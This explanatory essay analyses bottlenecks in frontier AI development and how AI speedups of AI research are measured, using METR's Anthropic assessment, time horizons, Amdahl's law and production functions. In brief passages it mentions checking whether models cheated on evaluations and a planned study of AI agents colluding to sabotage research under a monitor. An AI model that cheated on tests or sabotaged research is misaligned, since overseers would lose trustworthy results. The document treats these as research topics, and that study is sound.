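# Bottlenecks that AI does not speed up in frontier AI development

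## The steps of frontier AI development and what makes one a bottleneck

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. AI systems now do much of the coding at these companies and a growing share of the research. Other steps take about as long as they did before, because better software does not speed up building a power station, completing a months-long training run or growing cells in a dish. Such a step is a bottleneck if it limits the pace of the whole process even when the other steps get much faster. Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on which steps are bottlenecks, because these determine how much a developer gains from AI labour, meaning research or engineering work that AI systems do instead of people.

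### From buying chips to using the model

Developers train and run models on specialised chips, which they buy or rent in very large numbers. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies. Google and Meta own enormous numbers of chips, but their frontier laboratories get only some of them. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion.

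Then the developer needs data. Staff and contractors gather text, images and code, much of it from the internet. They remove duplicates and filter out harmful material. Data for a language model is measured in tokens, pieces of text that are on average a little shorter than an English word.

Before committing to an expensive training run, researchers try out ideas on small models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, which then suggest new ideas. All of it needs experiment compute, the computing power used for testing research ideas rather than for the final training run or serving users. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs behind released models took about 10% of what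 OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. At two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were about 12% and 23%. The rest went on experiments, models that the companies never released, and synthetic data, which is training data that AI models produce.

The training run begins with pre-training. The developer feeds the model trillions of tokens, and the training program keeps adjusting the model's weights so that it predicts the next token better. The weights are numbers that set how strongly the parts of the network act on one another. The finished weights are the product of the whole effort, and whoever holds them can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, puts pre-training at weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model. An important part of it is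 reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Exact timetables for frontier models are mostly secret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that no longer disclose dataset sizes or training durations for several of their largest systems. Olmo 3, a much smaller model, has an unusually full public record because the Allen Institute for AI published its data, code and training logs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger version took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation, on 1,024 H100 chips. Pre-training on 5.5 trillion tokens, with two short follow-up stages, took about 47 of those days. Post-training took nine, partly because the team ran each stage several times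 to find good settings and because machines failed.

Those 56 days don't include the time the team spent beforehand working out the recipe on smaller models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) adds up the chip-hours for the whole Olmo 3 project and reports that 82% went to development, including comparisons of data mixtures and failed runs. It also reports that during reinforcement learning, the chips that update the weights stood idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for other chips to generate the model's practice answers, which averaged over 10,000 tokens each. Frontier runs follow the same sequence of stages, but they are far larger, so the number of days does not carry over to them.

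During and after training, the developer evaluates the model for ability and for safety. Good results before release do not reliably predict how a model performs in real use, a weakness that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evaluation gap". The developer also has to secure the weights, since a thief who copies them gets the result of all the earlier steps without paying for them. The developer then releases the model, usually as a product or a paid API that keeps the weights on the company's own machines, and sometimes as a free download. Other people then put the model to use, as when a bank reorganises a procedure around it or a biologist tests its suggestion in the laboratory. In practice these steps overlap, and companies go back and forth between training, testing and release.

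### Faster work and faster progress

A speedup is the old time for a task divided by the new time. Suppose a researcher used to spend ten days writing the code for an experiment and now spends one. The speedup for that task is ten. If the experiment then needs twenty days to run on the chips, the whole job goes from thirty days to twenty-one, a speedup of about 1.4. No further improvement in coding can bring the job below twenty days.

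The same gap between a task and the whole appears in company figures. Anthropic has put the overall gain to its research and development from its Mythos model at "well short of" a doubling. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out that researchers could still be getting through their own work more than twice as fast, because research and development depends on computing power as well as labour. A reported speedup therefore needs to specify which task it covers.

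A slow step is a bottleneck only if other work has to wait for it. A data centre takes a long time to build, but a company that ordered one early enough does not have to wait for it. A step can also become a bottleneck without changing, because work now reaches it faster.

### Amodei's five limits on the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave an early statement of the idea in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He argued that these copies would not transform the world in days, but would do far more than sceptics expect. His reasoning borrows from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei treats intelligence as the same kind of input, and uses the term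 "marginal returns to intelligence" for what more of it brings when the other inputs stay fixed.

The essay lists five things that limit those returns. One is the speed of the outside world. Cells, animals and hardware run at their own pace, people take time to reply, and many experiments cannot start until an earlier one has finished. Another is the need for data. Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator measurements to choose between them, and greater ingenuity would help only, perhaps, by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. A third is intrinsic complexity. Some systems are chaotic, such as three bodies moving under one another's gravity, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than computers do today.

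The fourth item is constraints from humans, which include laws, the rules for clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. The last item is physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before it becomes unreliable.

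Amodei was writing mainly about medicine, poverty and government, and his list has no separate item for computing power because he assumes from the outset that the chips to run millions of copies exist. For AI development this is a gap, since computing power is central to the argument over how fast AI could improve itself. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, names two main obstacles to a runaway improvement in AI software. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and each new generation of model may take months to train. Forethought considers both obstacles real but thinks developers could plausibly work around them.

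Amodei also allowed that people may find workarounds for limits that are hard in the short run. For example, researchers might learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, and governments might simplify clinical trials. Only the physical laws are fixed. On this view, the other inputs limit intelligence severely at first and less over time. That prediction is much harder to check than the list. Someone who says a limit will last has to argue that nobody, however able, will find a way around it, while someone who expects a workaround should be able to say what it is and roughly when it will come.

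### Four questions for a claimed bottleneck

Amodei recommended asking of any task "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" To settle whether a particular step is a bottleneck, it helps to break that up:

1. Would the step still take as long if AI labour were free and unlimited?
2. Can money buy more of what is scarce?
3. Can another input replace it?
4. How long would loosening it take?

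If labour were free, no delay would come from having too few people or too few hours. The remaining delays would be waits for things like a run to finish, a delivery or a signature. Which steps remain bottlenecks also depends on how good the imagined labour is. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude models could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but remained much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue. A step that waits for that kind of judgement is a bottleneck with these models but might not be with their successors, so a claim about it should state what AI it assumes. Real AI labour is also not free, because it runs on chips that experiments and paying customers need too.

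An input is scarce, rather than just expensive, when more money can't buy more of it, and an input may be scarce for the whole industry but not for one company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. A company with that share can still get more by outbidding other users, and OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. When every developer bids at once, the price of chips rises well before the number of chips does.

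Some shortages matter less because people can switch to something else. Better software, for example, can reduce the need for chips. Forethought estimated in 2025 that better software alone was halving the computing power needed to reach a given level of language model performance about every six months. Synthetic data has also replaced some of the work of human labellers in post-training. But a substitute may use up another scarce input. Researchers need to run experiments to find better software, and the Olmo 3 team spent about 4.9 million chip-hours on a supercomputer to generate its synthetic data.

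The question about time concerns lead time, the time between deciding to build or buy something and having it in use. A shortage that takes four years to end may determine most of what happens in the next five years, while one that a company can end in a month hardly affects a forecast for that period.

A step is most convincingly a bottleneck when unlimited labour would not speed it up, money would not help, nothing else could do the same job, and every remedy would take years. Some steps may meet only some of these conditions. For example, a step may hold back a small company but not a rich one, or hold back every company but only for two years.

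### Writing code and growing cells

Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code being added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even if the true gain is much smaller, writing code is not a bottleneck, because with unlimited AI labour it would take almost no time. Money also buys more of that labour straight away, and AI can replace the engineer's hours.

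The extra code did create a queue at a later step, human review, which Anthropic found had become a new bottleneck. The answers are less clear for this step. Unlimited AI labour would shorten the queue only as far as the company trusted AI reviewers. Anthropic checked its automated reviewer against past incidents on its Claude website and concluded that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them, which makes it a partial substitute for a human reviewer. The company can hire more reviewers, but they need time to learn the code. It is hard to say how long the constraint will last, because AI coding ability can change a good deal within months. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%, as judged by another copy of Claude.

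A biologist who wants to see how a drug affects a type of cell must first grow a culture of those cells. Amodei notes that this can take days or even weeks, with no obvious way to speed it up. Unlimited AI labour could plan the experiment better, direct the laboratory robots and interpret the results immediately, but the cells would still divide at the same rate.

With more money, a laboratory can buy more incubators and grow more cultures at once. This helps when the experiments do not depend on one another, and Amodei believes that many, perhaps most, of the major discoveries in biology are independent in this way. More incubators do not shorten a chain of five experiments in which each starts from the result of the last. Such a chain takes serial time, meaning time that passes because one step must wait for another, however many workers there are. If each culture takes two weeks, the chain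 takes ten weeks regardless of the laboratory's budget.

It is harder to say whether something else could replace the culture. A computer model that accurately predicted the cells' response would make some cultures unnecessary, and a better choice of experiments might cut the chain from five to three. Nobody can give a firm date for a model that accurate. Biologists would have to develop it and check it against living cells, and each check would take as long as the cells take to grow.

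## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

The ideal way to measure how much AI speeds up research would be to compare the same laboratory over the same year with and without AI. The closest practical substitute is an experiment that randomly selects which tasks a programmer may do with AI. By February 2026, these experiments had become difficult to run because developers were withholding tasks they would hate to do without AI. One developer told METR (2026) that they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. AI saves the most time on such tasks, so leaving them out makes the measured speedup too small.

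The remaining evidence is indirect. Lines of code measure activity, staff surveys measure how much faster people believe they work, and timed tasks measure what models can do. The rate at which new models improve is the closest measure of progress itself, but it is hard to tell how much of that progress AI caused.

### Lines of code

Anthropic measures its eightfold rise in code per engineer by counting the lines that engineers merged into the company's shared codebase. Anthropic reports that the count was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked for longer without help. The timing strongly suggests that AI caused the rise.

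The value of the extra lines of code is less clear. Some do jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic would not have put a person on that job for four years, so the fixes did not save four years of anyone's time.

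Code quality is a further problem. METR's *Notes* describe a test in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that AI agents had written and that had passed automatic checks. Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though they don't all agree.

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate research output from lines of code. If a line is worth as much as it was before 2025 and the code is no wordier, every standard economic model that Kwa considered implies that coding agents alone more than double what a researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree. Nobody has shown that the value of a line held steady while the number of lines rose eightfold.

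### What staff report

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people in its research teams how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model, compared with having no AI at all. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which avoids the problem of the 800 fixes. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that programmers overestimate how much AI helps them.

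Such estimates have risen steeply. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, heavy users reported a median gain of 2x and a mean above 3x. In comments that wunan reposted on the forum LessWrong, Hjalmar Wijk suspected that those numbers were already inflated. A year later, staff informally reported a gain of about 12x from Anthropic's internal models, according to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but had no part in its study of Anthropic.

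People who say AI makes them "four times" or "twelve times" more productive may mean very different things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a strict definition, under which a fourfold gain would leave Anthropic indifferent between its present situation and one in which its technical staff had no AI but did four hours' work in every hour, including meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding. The essay calls it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were helping that much. Cotra also warns against picturing a tenfold gain as ten researchers in place of one, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done. It is more like giving each researcher ten days of working time for every day that passes. Someone who answers "twelve" because a coding job now takes an hour instead of a day and a half is measuring only the speedup on that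 job, which is much narrower.

Cotra nevertheless takes the twelvefold figure seriously. Doubling overall progress requires a much larger speedup of the researchers, about tenfold in Cotra's rough model. Cotra calls that estimate very uncertain, and other reasonable assumptions would change it a lot, so the agreement between the two numbers is weak support for either.

Anthropic also relied on a staff survey when it argued, in its February 2026 Risk Report, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR reviewed that argument and found it inadequately supported. It thought the survey had too few respondents and too coarse a choice of answers, and it objected to how the questions were framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR criticised the report for overlooking that AI could speed up research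 substantially long before it automated all of it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but on other grounds, including its own tests of the model. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence.

METR (2026) designed a larger, better survey in May 2026. Respondents estimate in three different ways how much more value they produce with AI. They also report what payment they would accept to go without AI tools and what they spend on them. These questions make careless answers easier to spot, but they can't remove the basic difficulty that respondents have to imagine doing their present job without tools they now use all day.

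### The length of task a model can complete

Testing the models themselves avoids relying on people's opinions of their own work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains METR's main measure, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates task length to the model's chance of success. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the horizon is not the time a model spends working. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes.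 Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third on every run, failed another third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest.

The latest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

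A model with a 27-hour horizon cannot take over 27 hours of a researcher's job. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people timed on them start without background knowledge. A two-hour task is therefore one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and an engineer who knows the project would probably need less time. METR has also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores fall substantially when their work is judged as a whole instead of by an automatic check.

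The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its task set with a larger one, and the doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89 for the same models. In April, Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the best-known chart in AI might soon be obsolete. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the new set.

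Harder tasks take more work to prepare, which makes measurement something of a bottleneck too. AI can help write the tasks and can attempt them quickly, but METR also needs to know how long they take people, and AI can't do that part. Having two people do each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work. With more money, METR can have more people work at the same time, and it sometimes uses expert estimates when it has no reliable times. Running an evaluation then takes at least one or two weeks, although it should in theory take only about a day, because machines and tasks break and people have to check whether the model cheated. A delay of weeks matters more here than in most fields because the quantity being measured doubles in less than four months.

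Even a perfectly measured time horizon would measure ability rather than speedup, because it leaves out how much of a laboratory's work resembles the test tasks, how long people spend checking the results, and how long experiments take to run.

### The rate at which new models improve

If AI speeds up research, new models should improve faster than they used to. Measuring this requires a single scale for models released years apart. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* provides one by combining many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability. The speedup is the number of points a developer's models gain per month now, divided by the number they used to gain per month. Unlike the other measures, this one includes the effect of the slow steps. If engineers write code eight times as fast but then wait for chips, the index measures only how much the models improve.

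A point on the index has no natural size, so gaining points twice as fast may not mean making discoveries twice as fast. Progress can also speed up because a company buys more chips or trains a larger model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview's jump in ability, suggests that Anthropic may have used more computing power for that model than its earlier trend would imply. It also warns that Anthropic may tune its models more heavily to its internal benchmarks, which would raise their scores above those from independent tests.

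### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

An outsider needs a company's internal figures to separate these causes. Anthropic gave METR access to such figures from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to its unreleased models.

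METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The published measurement behind this conclusion uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

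The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. When METR varied its analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1, almost no acceleration, to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible explanation METR gives is that Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, which would exaggerate how fast it has improved since. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make competitors' scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

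The result also depends on unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test. Adding the most recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. With the internal models included, one can no longer argue that the pace stayed the same apart from a single jump at Mythos. That argument is possible with public models alone, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

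METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the effects of the different causes add together, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025, when the pace first picked up.

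METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This is important evidence against the view that a slow step will soon halt the acceleration, but it doesn't rule out that some steps are already slowing Anthropic down. Staff report working twelve times as fast, while progress has only doubled. We would expect this gap if much of the process had not sped up, but inflated self-reports would also produce it. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so readers can't see which steps METR looked at or how close any of them came to limiting progress.

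The redactions cover much more than bottlenecks. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is plausible, because a detailed account of what speeds up research would help a competitor. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can check the reasoning behind the 1.9 but have to trust METR on the 80%. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to put it together.

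### When "about two" crosses a threshold

Whether AI speeds up progress by slightly less or slightly more than a factor of two matters in practice, because Anthropic uses that factor in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models. According to Cotra, the test is whether overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and whether AI is plausibly the reason.

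In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version that METR read was less definite. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

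METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it had already met it. A measurement that ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 cannot settle whether the true value is just above or just below two, so a company that must act at two will have to rely on judgement, and it has an interest in what that judgement concludes.

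### Checkable answers and research judgement

METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, and other evidence of acceleration has the same limit. Epoch AI found a speedup on three measures of AI ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. In both fields, a computer can often check answers. This makes progress easy to measure and the tasks easy to train on, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. Benchmarks therefore tend to cover the work models improve at fastest. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration may be weaker where answers are harder to verify.

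Anthropic's own tests show how much the type of task matters. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still giving correct results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had made it run about 52 times as fast, whereas a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and that real training runs would speed up far less. The test is still useful for comparing models with each other and with people.

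In another experiment, Claude agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

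Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time and Mythos Preview won 64%. In the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's choice had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

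If every decision resembled one of these two groups, more than about two-thirds would have to be of the poor kind for Mythos Preview to beat the researcher more than half the time. Anthropic doesn't report how common such decisions are. The improvement from 51% to 64% in five months is evidence that models are gaining judgement, but it doesn't show that they have overtaken researchers. The judge was also a Claude model, and it knew how the researcher's choice had worked out but not what the alternative would have led to.

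Larger decisions, such as which project a team should take up next quarter, are even harder to score. Results may take months to arrive, and nobody finds out what the rejected projects would have produced. Anthropic argues that this matters less than it seems, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It also suggests that research taste may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire. Both claims are plausible, but time horizons and benchmark scores can do little to test them. Anthropic also reports that its staff, working with these models, already produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. That makes choosing well among them more important, and the available measures cover this part of research least.

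## Calculating how far one slow step limits the whole

Simple formulas show whether slow steps could explain the gap between the twelvefold speedup reported by Anthropic's staff and METR's estimate that the pace of progress has doubled. The right formula depends on whether the slow part is a step that other work waits for, such as a review, or an input that researchers use all the time, such as chips.

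### Steps that follow one another

Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and AI makes a share p of it faster by a factor s. That share now takes p/s, and the rest still takes 1 − p. The speedup of the whole project, S, is the old time divided by the new time:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors do little to speed up a program if much of it has to run in sequence.

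As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and S approaches its ceiling of 1/(1 − p). If coding takes half of a project, faster coding can at most double the project's speed. Coding eight times as fast already makes the project 1.8 times as fast, so further improvements in coding can add only another 0.2.

| Share of the old time that AI speeds up | Speedup of the whole if that share goes ten times as fast | Ceiling |
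|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

In the 90% row, the tenth of the work that did not change takes up more than half of the new, shorter project.

Amdahl's law can also be used to check claims about speedups. If someone now does their whole job twelve times as fast, the work that AI did not speed up can have taken at most a twelfth of their old time, so AI must have sped up at least about 92% of the job. Someone who spent a day a week in meetings, and still does, cannot be working twelve times as fast overall.

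Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but in practice they do more of whatever has become quicker to do. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) therefore distinguishes the speedup on old tasks, the speedup on new tasks and the gain in value. Only the first belongs in Amdahl's law. Suppose a researcher spends half the day on code and, with AI, writes eight times as much in the same hours. The old day's work would now take 56% of a day, a speedup of 1.8 on old tasks. The new day's work would have taken 4.5 days without AI, a speedup of 4.5 on new tasks. The gain in value lies between the two, because the extra code is usually worth less than the code the researcher would have written anyway.

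The mix of work seems to have changed at Anthropic. In a METR note, Thomas Kwa considers the case where researchers need code and other work in fixed proportions. If they used to spend half their time coding, even instant coding could at most double their output of code, because the other work that goes with it would then fill all their time. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code. Either the extra code substitutes for some other work, or a lot of it is padding or has little use.

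### A 42-day project with eight hours of agent work

In March 2026 Kwa described a two-hour tabletop exercise about what would slow METR down if AI could do far more of its work. Three METR researchers played themselves, with their real priorities, and pretended to have AI systems with a time horizon of about 200 hours. The best real systems then had a horizon of about 12 hours, and METR expected systems to reach 200 hours in another 12 to 18 months. The imagined systems completed half of all well-specified 200-hour tasks and 80% of 40-hour tasks. Kwa, as gamemaster, decided how well they did on vaguer work. Everything outside METR stayed as it was in February 2026, so the players still had to wait for replies from people elsewhere.

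The players recorded in a spreadsheet what they and their agents did in each hour of two simulated working days. Most estimated that they had worked three to five times as fast as they really could in February 2026, completing one to two weeks of work in two days. Kwa warns that optimism may have skewed the estimate. Two days is also too short to show the effect of a two-week wait.

Agents carried out ideas almost as soon as the players had them, so the players spent their time understanding results and checking the agents' work. On the second simulated day, one player was fully occupied working out what the other players' agents had built. Overnight, agents could do perhaps 200 hours of human work, but only on suitable jobs, such as improving a well-defined score. The players had to plan their projects to have one of these jobs ready each evening.

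Kwa also sketched how a complete project might go with such agents, using the example of a study of whether several AI agents could work together to sabotage research while a monitor watched them. In this sketch, the project takes about 42 days from first idea to publication. The agents work for about eight hours of that, not counting the time it takes to run the tests.

| What happens | Days |
|---|---|
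| A researcher develops the idea and writes a design | 2 |
| METR's leadership gives provisional approval | 2 |
| Several jobs run side by side, including extra training for public models and a wait for access to an unreleased one | 10 |
| Agents run the tests on these models | 2 |
| A researcher reads what the models did | 2 |
| A researcher and an agent write the post | 2 |
| METR's leadership reviews it | 5 |
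| The AI company reviews the findings | 14 |
| METR reviews the final version | 3 |

Approval and review take 24 of the project's 42 days. Agents work for eight of its roughly 1,000 hours, or 0.8%, so by Amdahl's law, even instant agents would make the project about 1.008 times as fast. If the AI company reviewed the findings in one week instead of two, it would save 21 times as much time as instant agents would.

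Agents already save most of the time they can on this project. Kwa estimates that one agent could build the tests in three hours, a job that would have taken more than two weeks in 2024. Doing just that job by hand would lengthen the project from six weeks to about eight.

Amdahl's law applies only to steps that wait for one another, and the steps in the table's ten-day block run at the same time. Training the public models and waiting for access each take ten days, so shortening only one of them saves no time. Contractors also spend six of those days checking some of the models' work, and cutting that to one day would not make the block finish earlier.

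A frontier company would not need another company's permission to test a model or publish a result. Without the access wait and the outside review, the project would take 28 days, partly because the training still needs ten days. Agent work would be just over 1% of the total. The numbers are Kwa's guesses, but they would have to be very wrong for faster agents to make much difference to this project.

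### Starting early and guessing the results

Kwa suggests that researchers could start long experiments before they know whether the project needs them. In the 42-day project, METR could begin the training and request access to the unreleased model without waiting two days for approval, which would shorten the project to 40 days. This saves time but uses more computing power, which is also scarce, and METR would have wasted that power if the leadership turned the project down. Starting early works best when experiments use little computing power and researchers can guess fairly well which ones they will need.

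Agents could also predict what a slow step will produce. Tom Cunningham, one of the players, imagined every draft arriving with an agent's predictions of particular colleagues' comments, the results of a survey not yet sent, and the scores on a benchmark not yet run. A researcher could revise until the agent predicted no more objections, then send the draft to real reviewers. This makes each round of review more useful and may reduce the number of rounds. If it made METR's final internal review unnecessary, the project would be three days shorter. But predicting the AI company's response does not replace its consent, so the 14 days remain. Predicted benchmark scores also need checking, especially when the experiment is meant to find something surprising.

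Kwa expects that people will also run several projects at once, which gets more done without making any single project faster. In the 42-day project, a researcher spends about six days, and part of another three, designing, reading and writing. One person could perhaps run five such projects at once if not for the effort of switching between them. Kwa thinks that at some point people would rather put extra work into each project than add another.

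### Chips and researchers together

Computing power is different from a review, because it isn't a separate step that begins when the researcher's work ends. Researchers use chips throughout, and they can often make up for having fewer of them by designing better experiments or running smaller ones. Economists describe such cases with a production function, which gives the output for any combination of inputs. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies a common one to AI research:

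Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power and L is research labour, including AI labour. All three equal 1 today. The weight of computing power is a, which is between 0 and 1, and r determines how easily one input can replace the other. The usual measure of this ease is the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). The formula is called the constant-elasticity function because this elasticity is the same for any amount of each input.

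When r is negative, L^r gets smaller as labour grows. For example, if r is −0.5, multiplying labour by 100 reduces L^r from 1 to 0.1. As labour grows without limit, L^r approaches zero, so if K stays at 1 the pace can never exceed a^(1/r). With a = 0.5, this ceiling is 32 for r = −0.2 and 4 for r = −0.5. Doubling the number of chips would double the ceiling.

The formula above is undefined when r is zero, but as r approaches zero it becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^a × L^(1 − a), which has no ceiling. With a = 0.5, the pace rises with the square root of labour, so quadrupling labour always doubles the pace.

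| r | Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The table assumes a = 0.5 and a fixed stock of chips. Its last row matches Amdahl's law for a project in which half the time is spent on work that gets faster, because the two formulas are identical when r = −1, with a in place of 1 − p. Amdahl's law therefore corresponds to a fairly pessimistic view of how well labour can replace computing power, although r = −1 is within the range of economists' estimates for other industries, which run from about −1.2 to −0.15.

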